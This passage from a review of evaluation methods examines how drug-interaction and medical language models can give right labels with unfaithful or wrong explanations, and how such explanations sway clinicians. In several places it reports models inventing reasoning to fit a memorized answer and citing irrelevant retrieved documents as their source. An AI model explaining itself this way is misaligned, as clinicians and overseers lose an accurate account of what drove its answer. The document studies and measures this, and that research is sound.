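When the database listed a shared enzyme or transporter for a pharmacokinetic interaction, the model used it. Hiding those entries lowered the model's AUC from about 0.88 to about 0.80, which is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An explanation that credited only the shared enzyme would therefore leave out much of what the prediction depended on. When the database listed no shared link, the drugs' names mattered more, so an explanation about an enzyme would probably be unfaithful even if it were true.

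The test with placeholders may have understated the database's role, because the model could still see that an entry was there. When Liang and colleagues instead blocked the direct flow of information within the network from the database entries to the answer, AUC for pharmacokinetic interactions with a listed link fell by 0.22.

Some models with access to the same kind of data hardly used it. Liang and colleagues replaced one drug in an interacting pair with another new drug that had no recorded interaction with the remaining drug, and measured how far the prediction moved on a scale from 0 to 1. For EmerGNN, the graph network that CBR-DDI builds on, the prediction moved 0.17 further when the original pair had a listed link than when it had none. The difference was 0.145 for the fine-tuned language model and about zero for TIGER and MKG-FENN, which also had access to the database. "Both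 drugs involve CYP3A4" could therefore be a largely faithful explanation of EmerGNN's prediction but an unfaithful explanation of TIGER's, even when both models predict the same label for the same pair.

### What MARD loses without similar pairs

Riyazat and colleagues removed the five similar known pairs from MARD's input, left everything else in place, including the enzyme facts, and ran the same trained model on the same 5,000 drug pairs. Macro-averaged F1 for the mechanism family fell from 0.533 to 0.178, not far above the 0.14 expected from guessing. The model predicted "metabolism" for 42.5% of pairs, although that was the correct label for only 14.3%, and abstained on 18.8%, up from 5.2%.

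The enzyme facts alone were clearly not enough for this model, so some of its explanations are incomplete. For example, the summary for voriconazole and axitinib mentions only the blocked enzyme, not the similar drug pairs that also pointed to "metabolism."

The fall may exaggerate how much the model normally relies on similar pairs. MARD always received them in training, so input without them was unfamiliar. A model trained without them might have learned to use the enzyme facts better.

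Two other experiments changed the input instead of removing part of it. In the first, Riyazat and colleagues altered one drug's enzyme entries, for example by changing a CYP3A4 inhibitor to a non-inhibitor. The model's confidence moved by an average of 0.21 when the entry was relevant to the pair and 0.04 when it wasn't. This is good evidence that the enzyme entries have some influence, although the researchers don't report how often the label changed. In the second, they replaced the context with context from a different mechanism family, and the predicted family changed in 63% of cases.

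MARD also did better on rarely seen drugs than on common ones. When it was confident enough to answer, it was right for 78% of pairs in the rarest tenth and 66% in the most common tenth. So it probably didn't just memorize which drugs interact, but it could still have copied from similar pairs, which it retrieves for rare drugs too.

### When the steps and the answer disagree

Riyazat and colleagues argue that MARD does more than copy its neighbours and then justify the result. Their main evidence is that the mechanism family most of its steps supported differed from the final answer in 33.8% to 56.1% of pairs. They reason that an explanation invented to justify an answer would always agree with it.

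The disagreement between the steps and the answer counts against the idea that the explanation was invented afterward to justify the answer. But it also shows that the stated reasoning often didn't determine the answer. If the steps point to "metabolism" and the answer is "adverse effects," the steps don't justify the answer or fully explain where it came from, so the explanation is unfaithful even if it wasn't written to fit the answer.

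The accuracy figures also suggest that the model must have used something besides its stated steps, and the labels of the similar pairs are an obvious candidate. In the test with a random division of pairs, about 52% of the answers were right, but the steps favoured the right family in only about 35% of pairs. In 24–27% of pairs, the answer was right but most of the steps were wrong, which is roughly half of the pairs answered correctly. The figures for the steps come from a simple majority vote, which can misjudge an explanation whose last step correctly overrules the earlier ones.

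Riyazat and colleagues also point out that following the steps sometimes helps. When the model was less than fully confident and certain other conditions held, they replaced its final answer with the family favoured by the steps. This raised macro-averaged F1 by 1.4 to 1.9 points, so the steps contain information that the final answer doesn't reflect. But training the model to follow its steps in such cases lowered the score from 0.527 to 0.506 in one version and 0.515 in another.

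The paper's other arguments that MARD doesn't just copy labels from similar pairs are weaker. One is that MARD picked the right subtype in 81–89% of cases where it had the right family, though five similar pairs can't supply the right choice among 147 subtypes. But metabolism and excretion have only one subtype each, and three other families have two or three, so the right family often settles the subtype. Another is that a system that only copied labels couldn't cite real DrugBank facts. That is true, but a model can copy a label and then find real facts to go with it.

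### Swapping the two drugs

A drug interaction doesn't depend on which drug the user types first. If swapping their order changes the predicted mechanism, the order influenced the prediction. An explanation that gives only pharmacological reasons is then unfaithful because it omits that influence.

Swapping the order of the two drugs made an early version of MARD, which only imitated larger models, give inconsistent answers about the mechanism family or direction in 51.4% of pairs. Training on both orders, with a penalty when the predicted directions didn't match, reduced this rate to 24.9%. Giving more weight to better training examples lowered it to 12.9%, and training the model to prefer consistent and correct outputs lowered it to 10.8%. Combining several answers when using the model left the rate at about 10%.

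This is a large improvement in consistency, but consistent answers can still be wrong. In one analysis, MARD gave the right family in both orders for 47.5% of pairs and the same wrong family in both orders for 43.4%. The two orders disagreed more often under stricter scoring, for about one pair in five when the family, subtype and direction all had to match.

### Changing how a drug works

Changing the mechanism is a more demanding test, because a model can't pass it by repeating a memorized answer. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (Mohan and Karaletsos, November 2025) presents a dataset of 6,000 such questions, but they concern how a drug treats a disease, not how two drugs interact.

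Each question started from a known chain of causes that links a drug to a disease. Mohan and Karaletsos added, removed or reversed one link and presented the change as an observation in certain patients. The model had to work out whether the drug would still help. For comparison, some changes involved a protein unrelated to the mechanism, so the right answer was that the drug's effect stayed the same.

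Each question had two versions, one that required the model to recall the normal mechanism and one that supplied it in the prompt. The last column of the table covers the hardest questions, which removed or reversed a link in the middle of the chain and didn't supply the mechanism.

| Model | Accuracy, mechanism recalled | Accuracy, mechanism supplied | Changed middle link, mechanism recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
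| GPT-4o | 60% | 86% | 16% |
| o3-mini | 63% | 92% | 22% |
| o3 | 71% | 95% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 97% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 94% | 41% |

The models could usually follow a change to a mechanism they were given, but they struggled to recall the mechanism themselves and recognize that the change affected it. Changes to the drug's own action were easier. When o4-mini wasn't given the mechanism, it answered 89% of those questions correctly, compared with 64% when the change was to a later step in the mechanism.

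The scores in the last column are probably too low. The most common answer was that the change only partly blocked the drug, and in at least one case this was correct because the drug had another route that the source database didn't list. Accepting that answer raises the scores to between 55% and 85%. Mohan and Karaletsos put the true scores between the original and raised ones.

Some of the errors look as if the model kept a memorized conclusion and produced reasoning to fit it. One question changed the facts so that the antibiotic ceftriaxone increased the activity of a bacterial protein it normally suppresses. The explanation from o4-mini was that a higher dose might then be needed, although a higher dose would make the problem worse. When the change involved an irrelevant protein, wrong answers often treated that protein as part of the mechanism. A reader who didn't know the mechanism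 could easily believe these explanations.

Mohan and Karaletsos scored the answers, not whether the explanations were faithful, and newer models would probably do better. But their method would suit drug pairs well. Researchers could tell a model that CYP3A4 doesn't break down simvastatin in certain patients, then ask whether clarithromycin is still a problem for them. Comparing its answers when the prompt does and doesn't describe the normal mechanism would help separate a model that ignores the change from one that lacks the information to work out what the change affects.

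### Right answers beside irrelevant sources

Many systems retrieve documents and give them to the model before it answers, so a reader may assume that the answer came from those documents. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, tested this kind of system with 25 models and 104 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist judged the retrieved text relevant for only 48 of the questions.

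On average, 37.4% of all responses were correct even though the retrieved text was irrelevant. That is about 70% of the responses to the 56 questions with irrelevant text. GPT-5 answered 47 of the 56 correctly, and the smallest model, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, answered 22. Some of these answers were correct by luck, but the larger models evidently knew much of the material already.

Relevant text raised average accuracy from 68% to 81%, while accuracy with irrelevant text rose from about 66% to 70%. The models therefore used the documents when they helped but could manage without them. Any incorrect or off-topic content disqualified a text from counting as relevant, so some of the "irrelevant" texts may have contained a useful passage.

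The same could happen with a drug interaction. A model whose training data covered clarithromycin and simvastatin can receive an irrelevant document, give the right label and mechanism, and cite the document as its source. Wind and colleagues didn't report how often explanations credited irrelevant text. A developer could find out by replacing the retrieved document with one about unrelated drugs and checking how often the model cites the replacement.

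## How should label and explanation be scored together?

Separate averages for labels and explanations give only a range for how often a right label comes with a wrong explanation. If a system gets 90% of its labels and 80% of its explanations right, between 10% and 20% of all pairs have a right label with a wrong explanation.

### What separate averages hide

The upper limit is 20% because only 20% of the explanations are wrong, and all of them could accompany right labels. The lower limit applies when as many wrong explanations as possible accompany wrong labels. Only 10% of the labels are wrong, so the other half of the wrong explanations must accompany right ones. If *a* is the share of labels that are right and *e* is the share of explanations that are right, the general rule is

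$$\max(0,\; a-e)\;\le\; P(\text{right label, wrong explanation})\;\le\; \min(a,\; 1-e)$$

The table shows two invented systems at these limits, each tested on 1,000 pairs.

| | A: explanation right | A: explanation wrong | B: explanation right | B: explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | 800 | 100 | 700 | 200 |
| **Label wrong** | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 |

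Both systems would score 90% and 80%, but system B has twice as many right labels with wrong explanations. The possible range widens as accuracy falls. If labels and explanations are each right 60% of the time, between 0% and 40% of all pairs could have a right label and a wrong explanation.

Three further quantities separate the two systems.

| Quantity | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, as a share of all pairs | 80% | 70% |
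| Explanations right among right labels | 89% | 78% |
| Explanations right among wrong labels | 0% | 100% |

Label accuracy and the last two rows are enough to reconstruct the whole table of counts.

A score also depends on whether a study divides by all cases or only by those with right answers. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) reports both figures in its tests of methods that save memory by deleting parts of a reasoning model's stored working. On a 2026 mathematics contest, the unmodified model solved 56.7% of the problems, and 11.8% of its right answers had reasoning that was not fully correct. With one deletion method, the model solved 6.7%, and half of its right answers had flawed reasoning.

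Right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 6.7% to 3.3% of all problems, but only because the model had so few right answers left. The contest has just 30 problems, and the model got two right, one of them with flawed reasoning.

System B's 100 correct explanations with wrong labels are quite possible if the label gives a severity or an interaction type. For example, MARD's explanation of the interaction between voriconazole and axitinib was correct, but its label was "adverse risk" instead of "metabolism". Such cases would be nearly impossible with yes-or-no labels, because a correct account of an interaction contradicts the label "no interaction". A study therefore needs to state which kind of label it scored.

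### Non-interacting pairs and abstentions

Counting a standard sentence such as "there are no known interactions" as a correct explanation for non-interacting pairs raises the average explanation score, even though the sentence describes no mechanism. Suppose half of 1,000 pairs interact and a system labels 90% of each half correctly. It gives the right mechanism for 60% of the interactions it detects and writes the standard sentence for every pair it labels as non-interacting. Its explanations would then be scored as correct for 80% of the correctly labeled pairs, (270 + 450) / 900, compared with 60% if only the interacting pairs were counted.

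Researchers can avoid this by calculating explanation correctness only for pairs that interact. For pairs correctly labelled as non-interacting, they can separately report whether any claims about the drugs are true. If a system misses an interaction, its explanation should count as wrong, since the mechanism it rules out exists.

When a model predicts an interaction that the database doesn't list, any mechanism it gives is false if the drugs truly don't interact, but the database may have omitted a real interaction. Experts should therefore check a sample of these apparent false alarms before a study counts all of their explanations as wrong.

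Sun and colleagues used a different grade for explanations of false alarms. Graders could call an explanation "related" if it described specific properties of the drugs. In one case, GPT-3.5 predicted that zinc sulfate would interfere with the absorption of the cancer drug daunorubicin. Zinc can reduce the absorption of some medicines, but doctors give daunorubicin into a vein, so it doesn't need to be absorbed from the gut. Graders called the explanation related, although its mechanism can't apply to this pair.

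When a system abstains, or declines to answer, its response is neither a right nor a wrong label. But a system can improve its average by abstaining on hard pairs, so a study should also report the share of pairs the system answered. Suppose a system answers 600 of 1,000 interacting pairs and gets both label and explanation right for 480. That is 80% of the pairs it answered and 48% of all pairs.

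In Riyazat and colleagues' tests, combining several answers and abstaining on uncertain pairs raised MARD's macro-averaged F1 from 0.532 to 0.677, but the system then answered only 38.7% of pairs. They also set confidence thresholds meant to make 85% of the answers in each mechanism family correct, but on the main test the system answered 74% of pairs and got only 64% of those right. An abstention rule's accuracy therefore needs to be measured rather than assumed from its target.

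### When a passed check supports the label

If an explanation of an interaction is true, the label "interaction" must be right. But readers rarely know that an explanation is true, and usually know only that it passed some check, such as a database comparison or a model judge's review.

A pass supports the label only if explanations beside right labels pass more often than explanations beside wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of labels that are right, *p*<sub>1</sub> the pass rate beside right labels, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the pass rate beside wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a label is right after its explanation passes is

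$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{a\,p_1}{a\,p_1 + (1-a)\,p_0}$$

Suppose 800 of 1,000 labels are right, and explanations pass for 90% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 720 right labels and 120 wrong ones have explanations that pass, so a label whose explanation passes has a 720/840 chance of being right, or about 86%. The table compares this check with two weaker ones.

| Pass rate beside right labels | Pass rate beside wrong labels | Label right after a pass | Label right after a fail |
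|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 86% | 50% |
| 90% | 85% | 81% | 73% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

All three checks pass 90% of the explanations given with correct labels, but passing the third is no evidence that a label is correct, because that check also passes 90% of the explanations given with wrong labels. If a developer reports only that "90% of explanations for correct predictions passed", readers can't tell whether a pass is evidence for the label. They also need the pass rate for incorrect predictions.

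In this table, a fail changes the probability more than a pass does. Similarly, the low-confidence warning for MARD's answers changes the probability more when it is present than when it is absent. Only 10% of the answers with the warning were right, but so few had it that accuracy among the rest was 55%, compared with 51% overall. The check is good for finding answers to distrust but adds little support for the rest.

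An explanation that names real causes of a model's answer can even be a sign that the label is wrong. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 questions based on the US medical licensing exam. Each model named clinical concepts as the reasons for its answer. Bolla and colleagues then removed each concept from the question and asked again, counting the concept as a real cause if the answer changed. On average, 21% of the concepts named for right answers passed this test, compared with 40% of those named for wrong answers.

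About 80% of the answers were right. If we treat those averages as pass rates for a single concept, a pass lowers the probability that the answer is right from 80% to about 68%.

Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. But removal tests can also miss redundant clues, which are likely in easy questions, while an uncertain answer may change after almost any edit. This fits their finding that models that answered a question more consistently across repeated runs tended to score lower on that question. The score also doesn't subtract the changes that removing an irrelevant concept would cause. The test may still provide some evidence about faithfulness, but passing it is no reason to believe the answer.

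In the ExDDI sample, if "matching" and "related" both count as passes, GPT-3.5's explanations passed for three of the six interactions it detected and 15 of its 24 false alarms. Six interactions are far too few to establish a rate, but a check that accepts anything relevant to the drugs could easily pass explanations for false alarms more often than those for correct detections.

Knowing for certain that an explanation is right doesn't always make its label more likely to be right. In system A, every right explanation accompanies a right label. In system B, only 700 of the 800 right explanations do. That is 87.5%, slightly below the 90% of all system B's labels that are right. A reader who learns that one of system B's explanations is right should therefore become slightly less confident in its label.

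### What makes a check independent

When a model writes its label and explanation from the same inputs, the explanation isn't independent evidence that the label is correct. If the input wrongly lists a new antibiotic as a CYP3A4 inhibitor, the model can predict a false interaction with simvastatin and then cite the same error to explain it.

The formula allows for this dependence if researchers measure the pass rates on the system's own explanations. It is a mistake, though, to count further passes as independent evidence. If explanations pass 90% of the time when the label is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, one pass raises the probability that a label is right from 80% to 86%. A second, independent pass at the same rates would raise it to 90%. But if the same model writes the second explanation and it passes whenever the first does, the probability stays at 86%.

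Researchers can test whether two checks are independent by running the second on wrong labels that passed the first. Suppose the second check passes 60% of wrong labels overall. If it also passes 60% of this group, it is no more likely to err on labels the first check missed. If it passes 95%, the two checks tend to miss the same wrong labels. Researchers need to make the same comparison for right labels.

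A check is more likely to be independent if it uses information the model didn't have. A laboratory test of whether the antibiotic blocks CYP3A4 would qualify, as would a pharmacist who works out the interaction before reading the model's text. The program that checks MARD's citations doesn't qualify, because it compares them with the DrugBank facts the model received. If those facts contain an error, the model can give a wrong label and a wrong explanation and still pass the check.

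A different kind of model can provide a partly independent check on the label. Riyazat and colleagues accepted an answer only when MARD and a conventional neural network predicted the same mechanism family. The network relies mainly on chemical structure, so it uses partly different information. The two models agreed on 40% of novel pairs, and macro-averaged F1 on those pairs was 0.657, compared with 0.540 for MARD's best version on all novel pairs. Agreement was informative, but both models had learned from DrugBank's labels and could reproduce errors in them.

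Bolla and colleagues warn against relying on agreement between language models. In their study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9%. They conclude that two models can agree on an answer without corroborating each other.

The low overlap is weak support for that conclusion, because even a single model's lists overlapped by only about 3% to 14% when it answered the same question repeatedly. The measure may partly reflect differences in wording. It would be more useful to know how often one model repeats another's wrong answers.

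### Joint scores in use

Riyazat and colleagues combine the mechanism family, the subtype and the direction into one tiered score, which they describe in two ways. In the main text, the three parts have weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so a fully correct answer scores 1.0. In the appendix, the family alone scores 0.1, the family and subtype together score 0.2, and all three together score 0.7, so a fully correct answer scores only 0.7.

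The version of the score in the appendix can't have produced the published results. On the random split of pairs, MARD chose the right family 52.2% of the time, which would limit its score to 0.7 × 0.522, or 0.365. The paper reports 0.502, which is possible only if the weights are added together.

Even then, MARD's score of 0.502 is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on whether an answer with the wrong family can get credit. If such an answer scores zero, MARD got nearly everything else right whenever it chose the right family. If a correct direction adds 0.7 regardless of the family, MARD got the direction right for only about half of all pairs.

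The comparison with XGBoost, a conventional classifier, is also unclear. XGBoost predicts only the family, which it got right for 52.4% of novel pairs. Its score should therefore be at most 0.052, but the paper reports 0.163.

The three parts of the tiered score all belong to MARD's final answer and together form a more detailed label, so it does not really score labels and explanations jointly. An answer can earn full marks even if the reasoning steps before it point to another mechanism.

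*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) scores labels and explanations together on a benchmark of 1,992 cancer-staging cases. It reports the share of cases in which the model's answer is right and the share in which both the answer and its explanation are right. Dividing the second share by the first gives the proportion of right answers that also have a right explanation, shown in the last column.

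| Model | Answer right | Both right | Explanations right among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 57.6% | 50.7% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on matching questions | 64.8% | 59.6% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on fill-in-the-blank questions | 61.5% | 50.9% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B, edited with RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.1% | 63.4% | 97% |

RECIPE, a method for changing specific facts in a model, raised answer accuracy by 6.2 points. However, the share of cases where both the answer and the explanation were right fell by 1.5 points, and right answers with wrong explanations rose from 6.9% to 14.6% of all cases. The edited model's answers were almost as accurate as GPT-5.4's, but 23% of its right answers had wrong explanations, compared with about 3% of GPT-5.4's.

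These figures depend on how well Huang and colleagues graded the explanations, apparently with a model judge. Their joint score also counts every wrong answer as a failure, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers came with correct explanations. Without that number, readers can't tell how much a correct explanation should raise their confidence in an answer.

*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applied an even stricter rule to medical calculations, such as estimates of kidney function. A model gets credit only if it chooses the right formula, takes the right values from the patient's notes, does the arithmetic correctly and gives the right answer. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% under the original scoring to 43.6% under this rule.

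Some of that 19-point fall may have come from answers that were slightly off despite sound working, so it isn't the rate of right answers with wrong working. The original scoring accepted any answer within 5% of the correct one, while the new scoring allows an error of only 0.005 in an answer with two decimal places. Wang and colleagues also removed 108 faulty questions.

### One number or the full table?

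A strict joint score gives no credit for a right label with a wrong explanation, which is useful when developers choose between systems. Ai and colleagues found that the memory-saving methods with the most right answers in mathematics and science tended to have the worst reasoning. Ranking the methods by accuracy would have favoured those with less reliable explanations.

A single strict score, which counts a pair as correct only if both the label and the explanation are right, doesn't show which part failed. Suppose two systems each get both parts right for 70% of pairs. The first labels 95% of pairs correctly, and about 74% of those correct labels have right explanations. The second labels 72% correctly, and about 97% of those have right explanations. A hospital that wants to detect interactions might prefer the first system, while a researcher who wants to learn about mechanisms might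 prefer the second.

Recording which part failed first in each case solves much of this problem. Wang and colleagues did this for a system that looks up medical formulas and runs the arithmetic as computer code. Removing the formula lookup cut the system's strict score from 65% to 26%, and the share of failures that began with the formula rose from 21% to 72%. Removing the code cut the score to 53%, and the share that began with the arithmetic rose from 3% to 32%. A developer could see from these shares which part to repair. For drug interactions, a scorer could check the label first, then the mechanism, direction and consequence.

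Strict scores also compound grading errors. If each of four independent checks wrongly rejects 5% of correct parts, about 19% of entirely correct answers will fail at least one. Adding a claim to the checklist lowers the score even if the system hasn't changed, so two strict scores are comparable only if they use the same checks.

The joint share is still a good headline figure for ranking systems on the same test. Researchers should publish the full table of counts beside it, since readers can't work out the counts from the joint share alone.

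### A reporting template

The invented results below cover 1,000 pairs in which neither drug appeared in the training data. The label is the interaction type, and two pharmacists graded each explanation's mechanism, direction and consequence.

| Pairs | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Not stated or unsettled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting, label right | 324 | 81 | 27 | 432 |
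| Interacting, label wrong | 27 | 72 | 9 | 108 |
| Interacting, abstained | – | – | – | 60 |
| Non-interacting, label right | – | – | – | 340 |
| Non-interacting, false alarm | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Non-interacting, abstained | – | – | – | 20 |

All but the last row of the summary below cover only the interacting pairs.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs answered | 540 / 600 | 90% |
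| Labels right among answered pairs | 432 / 540 | 80% |
| Label and explanation both right, all pairs | 324 / 600 | 54% |
| Right label with wrong explanation, all pairs | 81 / 600 | 13.5% |
| Explanations right among right labels | 324 / 432 | 75% (95% interval 71–79%) |
| Explanations right among wrong labels | 27 / 108 | 25% |
| Earliest failure in answered pairs | 216 pairs without both parts right | Label 108, mechanism 42, direction 24, consequence 15, not stated or unsettled 27 |
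| Automatic check passed, right labels | 389 / 432 | 90% |
| Automatic check passed, wrong labels | 65 / 108 | 60% |
| Label right after a pass | 389 / 454 | 86% |
| Drug facts right beside a correct "no interaction" | 306 / 340 | 90% |

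## What does a wrong explanation do to the decisions of clinicians?

A joint score counts correct labels that come with wrong explanations, but the harm from those explanations depends on how clinicians use them.

### The mechanism guides the treatment

A doctor can tell from an interaction label that a prescription should change, and can use the mechanism to decide how. For example, clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so the doctor can look for an antibiotic that doesn't block the enzyme or a statin that the body clears mainly by another route, such as pravastatin. If the patient has to take clarithromycin, the doctor can also pause simvastatin, as the FDA advises.

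The table shows how two false explanations could change these decisions, even though the label "interaction" is right each time.

| Explanation | Treatment it suggests | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, so simvastatin rises | Change the antibiotic, change the statin or pause simvastatin | Each option lowers the risk |
| Statins and antibiotics of this class both damage muscle, and the risks add up | Pause simvastatin, since another statin or a related antibiotic would look no safer | The patient is safe but loses two options |
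| Simvastatin blocks CYP3A4, so clarithromycin rises | Lower the dose of clarithromycin and continue simvastatin | Simvastatin still rises, and the infection may get too little treatment |

The reversed explanation is the most dangerous because it leads the doctor to adjust the wrong drug. Similarly, a doctor who believed ExDDI's reversed explanation for imatinib and retapamulin might cut the dose of imatinib, a cancer drug, because of retapamulin, a skin ointment.

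Wrongly attributing an interaction to an enzyme can also make switching drugs look safer than it is. A doctor who was wrongly told that CYP3A4 causes the added muscle risk from simvastatin and daptomycin might switch the patient to pravastatin, which CYP3A4 barely metabolizes but which can also damage muscle.

### Accepting a wrong label

An explanation could help clinicians notice that a label is wrong, or it could make the wrong label more convincing. Pharmacists follow some wrong advice even without written reasons. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 US pharmacists compared photographs of filled prescriptions with reference images. Each pharmacist checked 100 prescriptions alone and 100 with AI advice, which was wrong 21% of the time. Half the pharmacists saw only whether features such as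 color and shape matched, and the other half also saw how confident the model was.

Without help, pharmacists accepted 94.6% of the correctly filled prescriptions. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting them, acceptance fell to 81.2% with the simple display and 86.2% with the confidence display. Lester and colleagues also conclude that showing confidence protected pharmacists from advice to approve the wrong drug, because pharmacists caught 83.3% of these errors with the confidence display and 76.7% with the simple one. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so these percentages represent 25 and 23 errors caught out of 30.

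In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. A random half saw explanations with the AI's predictions. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and its explanations but fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not prevent this drop. The explanations highlighted parts of chest X-rays, so clinicians had no written reasoning to check.

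More recent trials have used generated text, and the diagnosis in them corresponds to the interaction label. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) randomized 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

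Doctors scored 84.9% on average with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect of reading an error may be even larger.

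That trial had no group that saw wrong diagnoses without reasons, so it can't show whether the reasons made the wrong diagnoses more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomized 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step explanation. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or its top choice when it gave a list.

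| GPT-4's output | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, 12.2 points above those who worked alone and 7.2 points above those who saw the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the steps helped them recognize GPT-4's errors. The table supports this only when the steps are compared with the list, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the steps (30.4%) as with the short answer (25.0% to 30.6%).

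The 7.2-point advantage over the short answer seems to come from cases that GPT-4 got right. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with a short answer. Based on the group sizes and the percentages in the table, radiologists followed GPT-4 to a right diagnosis in 340 of 460 assessments (73.9%) with step-by-step explanations and 320 of 480 (66.7%) with the short answer. That difference is 7.2 points, which accounts for the whole advantage without any improvement in detecting errors.

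Citations may make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 doctors who treat skin conditions 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers.

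The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers decisions in which only the doctor or only the system was initially right.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the system | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, system right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
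| Doctor right, system wrong: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

These figures don't prove that the passages changed the doctors' minds. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. The second row also covers only 48 decisions. Still, a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer it doesn't establish, and a real but irrelevant citation in a drug-interaction explanation could mislead readers in the same way.

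### Rejecting a right label

A pharmacist who sees that an explanation has the drugs reversed could reasonably distrust the whole alert, and so dismiss a real interaction.

The results for radiologists are mixed. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its explanation was wrong, radiologists agreed with the diagnosis less often in the short-answer format (down 9 points) and the list format (down 13 points), but slightly more often in the step-by-step format. The percentages imply that the short-answer result depends on only two cases with wrong explanations, while the step-by-step result covers eight cases with right explanations and eight with wrong ones. The cases also differed in other ways. If the diagnosis was obvious from the image in the eight step-by-step cases with wrong explanations, radiologists could have reached it without reading GPT-4's reasoning.

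In Chanda and colleagues' study, missing support was more clearly associated with rejection. When the system was right and the doctor was wrong, but no passage seemed to support the system, doctors failed to switch in 33 of 50 decisions. Their caution was still sensible, because the system was right less often when its passages gave no support. If a developer improves a model's labels but not its explanations, clinicians may therefore not act on all of the improvement.

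### Adopting a wrong mechanism

A clinician can also accept a correct label and believe the false explanation beside it. Accuracy scores don't detect this. Spitzer and colleagues collected only the radiologists' diagnoses, so nobody knows whether the radiologists believed the eight wrong explanations that accompanied correct diagnoses. The Pakistani trial came closer to measuring this because its graders also scored the evidence that doctors gave for and against each diagnosis, but they included it in a single score with the diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

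Studies of people without medical training suggest that false explanations can have lasting effects. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with help from an AI. Incorrect written explanations made them less accurate both while they had the help and later, when they worked alone. A false explanation of a drug interaction could similarly affect a clinician's decisions about other patients. A pharmacist who was told that clarithromycin and simvastatin simply add to each other's muscle damage might not think of CYP3A4 when another patient takes simvastatin with ketoconazole.

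The architecture experiment used deliberately misleading explanations, which may differ from the plausible mistakes that language models make. A more direct test would give pharmacists a correct interaction label and randomly assign them a correct explanation, a reversed one, a false additive one or no explanation. They would then choose a treatment, which would show any immediate harm, and state the mechanism. Later they would assess a related drug pair without help, which would show whether they still relied on the false mechanism.

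### Why clinicians might still want explanations

Alerts without explanations don't work well either. Prescribers override most drug-interaction alerts, as *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) notes, and published rates range from 55% to 98%. They often do so because the alerts give too little context or aren't relevant enough to the patient. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed systematically reviewed 44 studies to examine the role of alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop responding because they see so many warnings.

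Clinicians can be right to override an alert, because many alerts concern interactions that don't matter for the patient. A review of research up to the end of 2024, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, describes the alerts' effect on patients as unproven. A good explanation could help a clinician tell which alerts to act on. If the alert for imatinib and retapamulin stated that little of the ointment enters the blood, a pharmacist could safely dismiss it in seconds.

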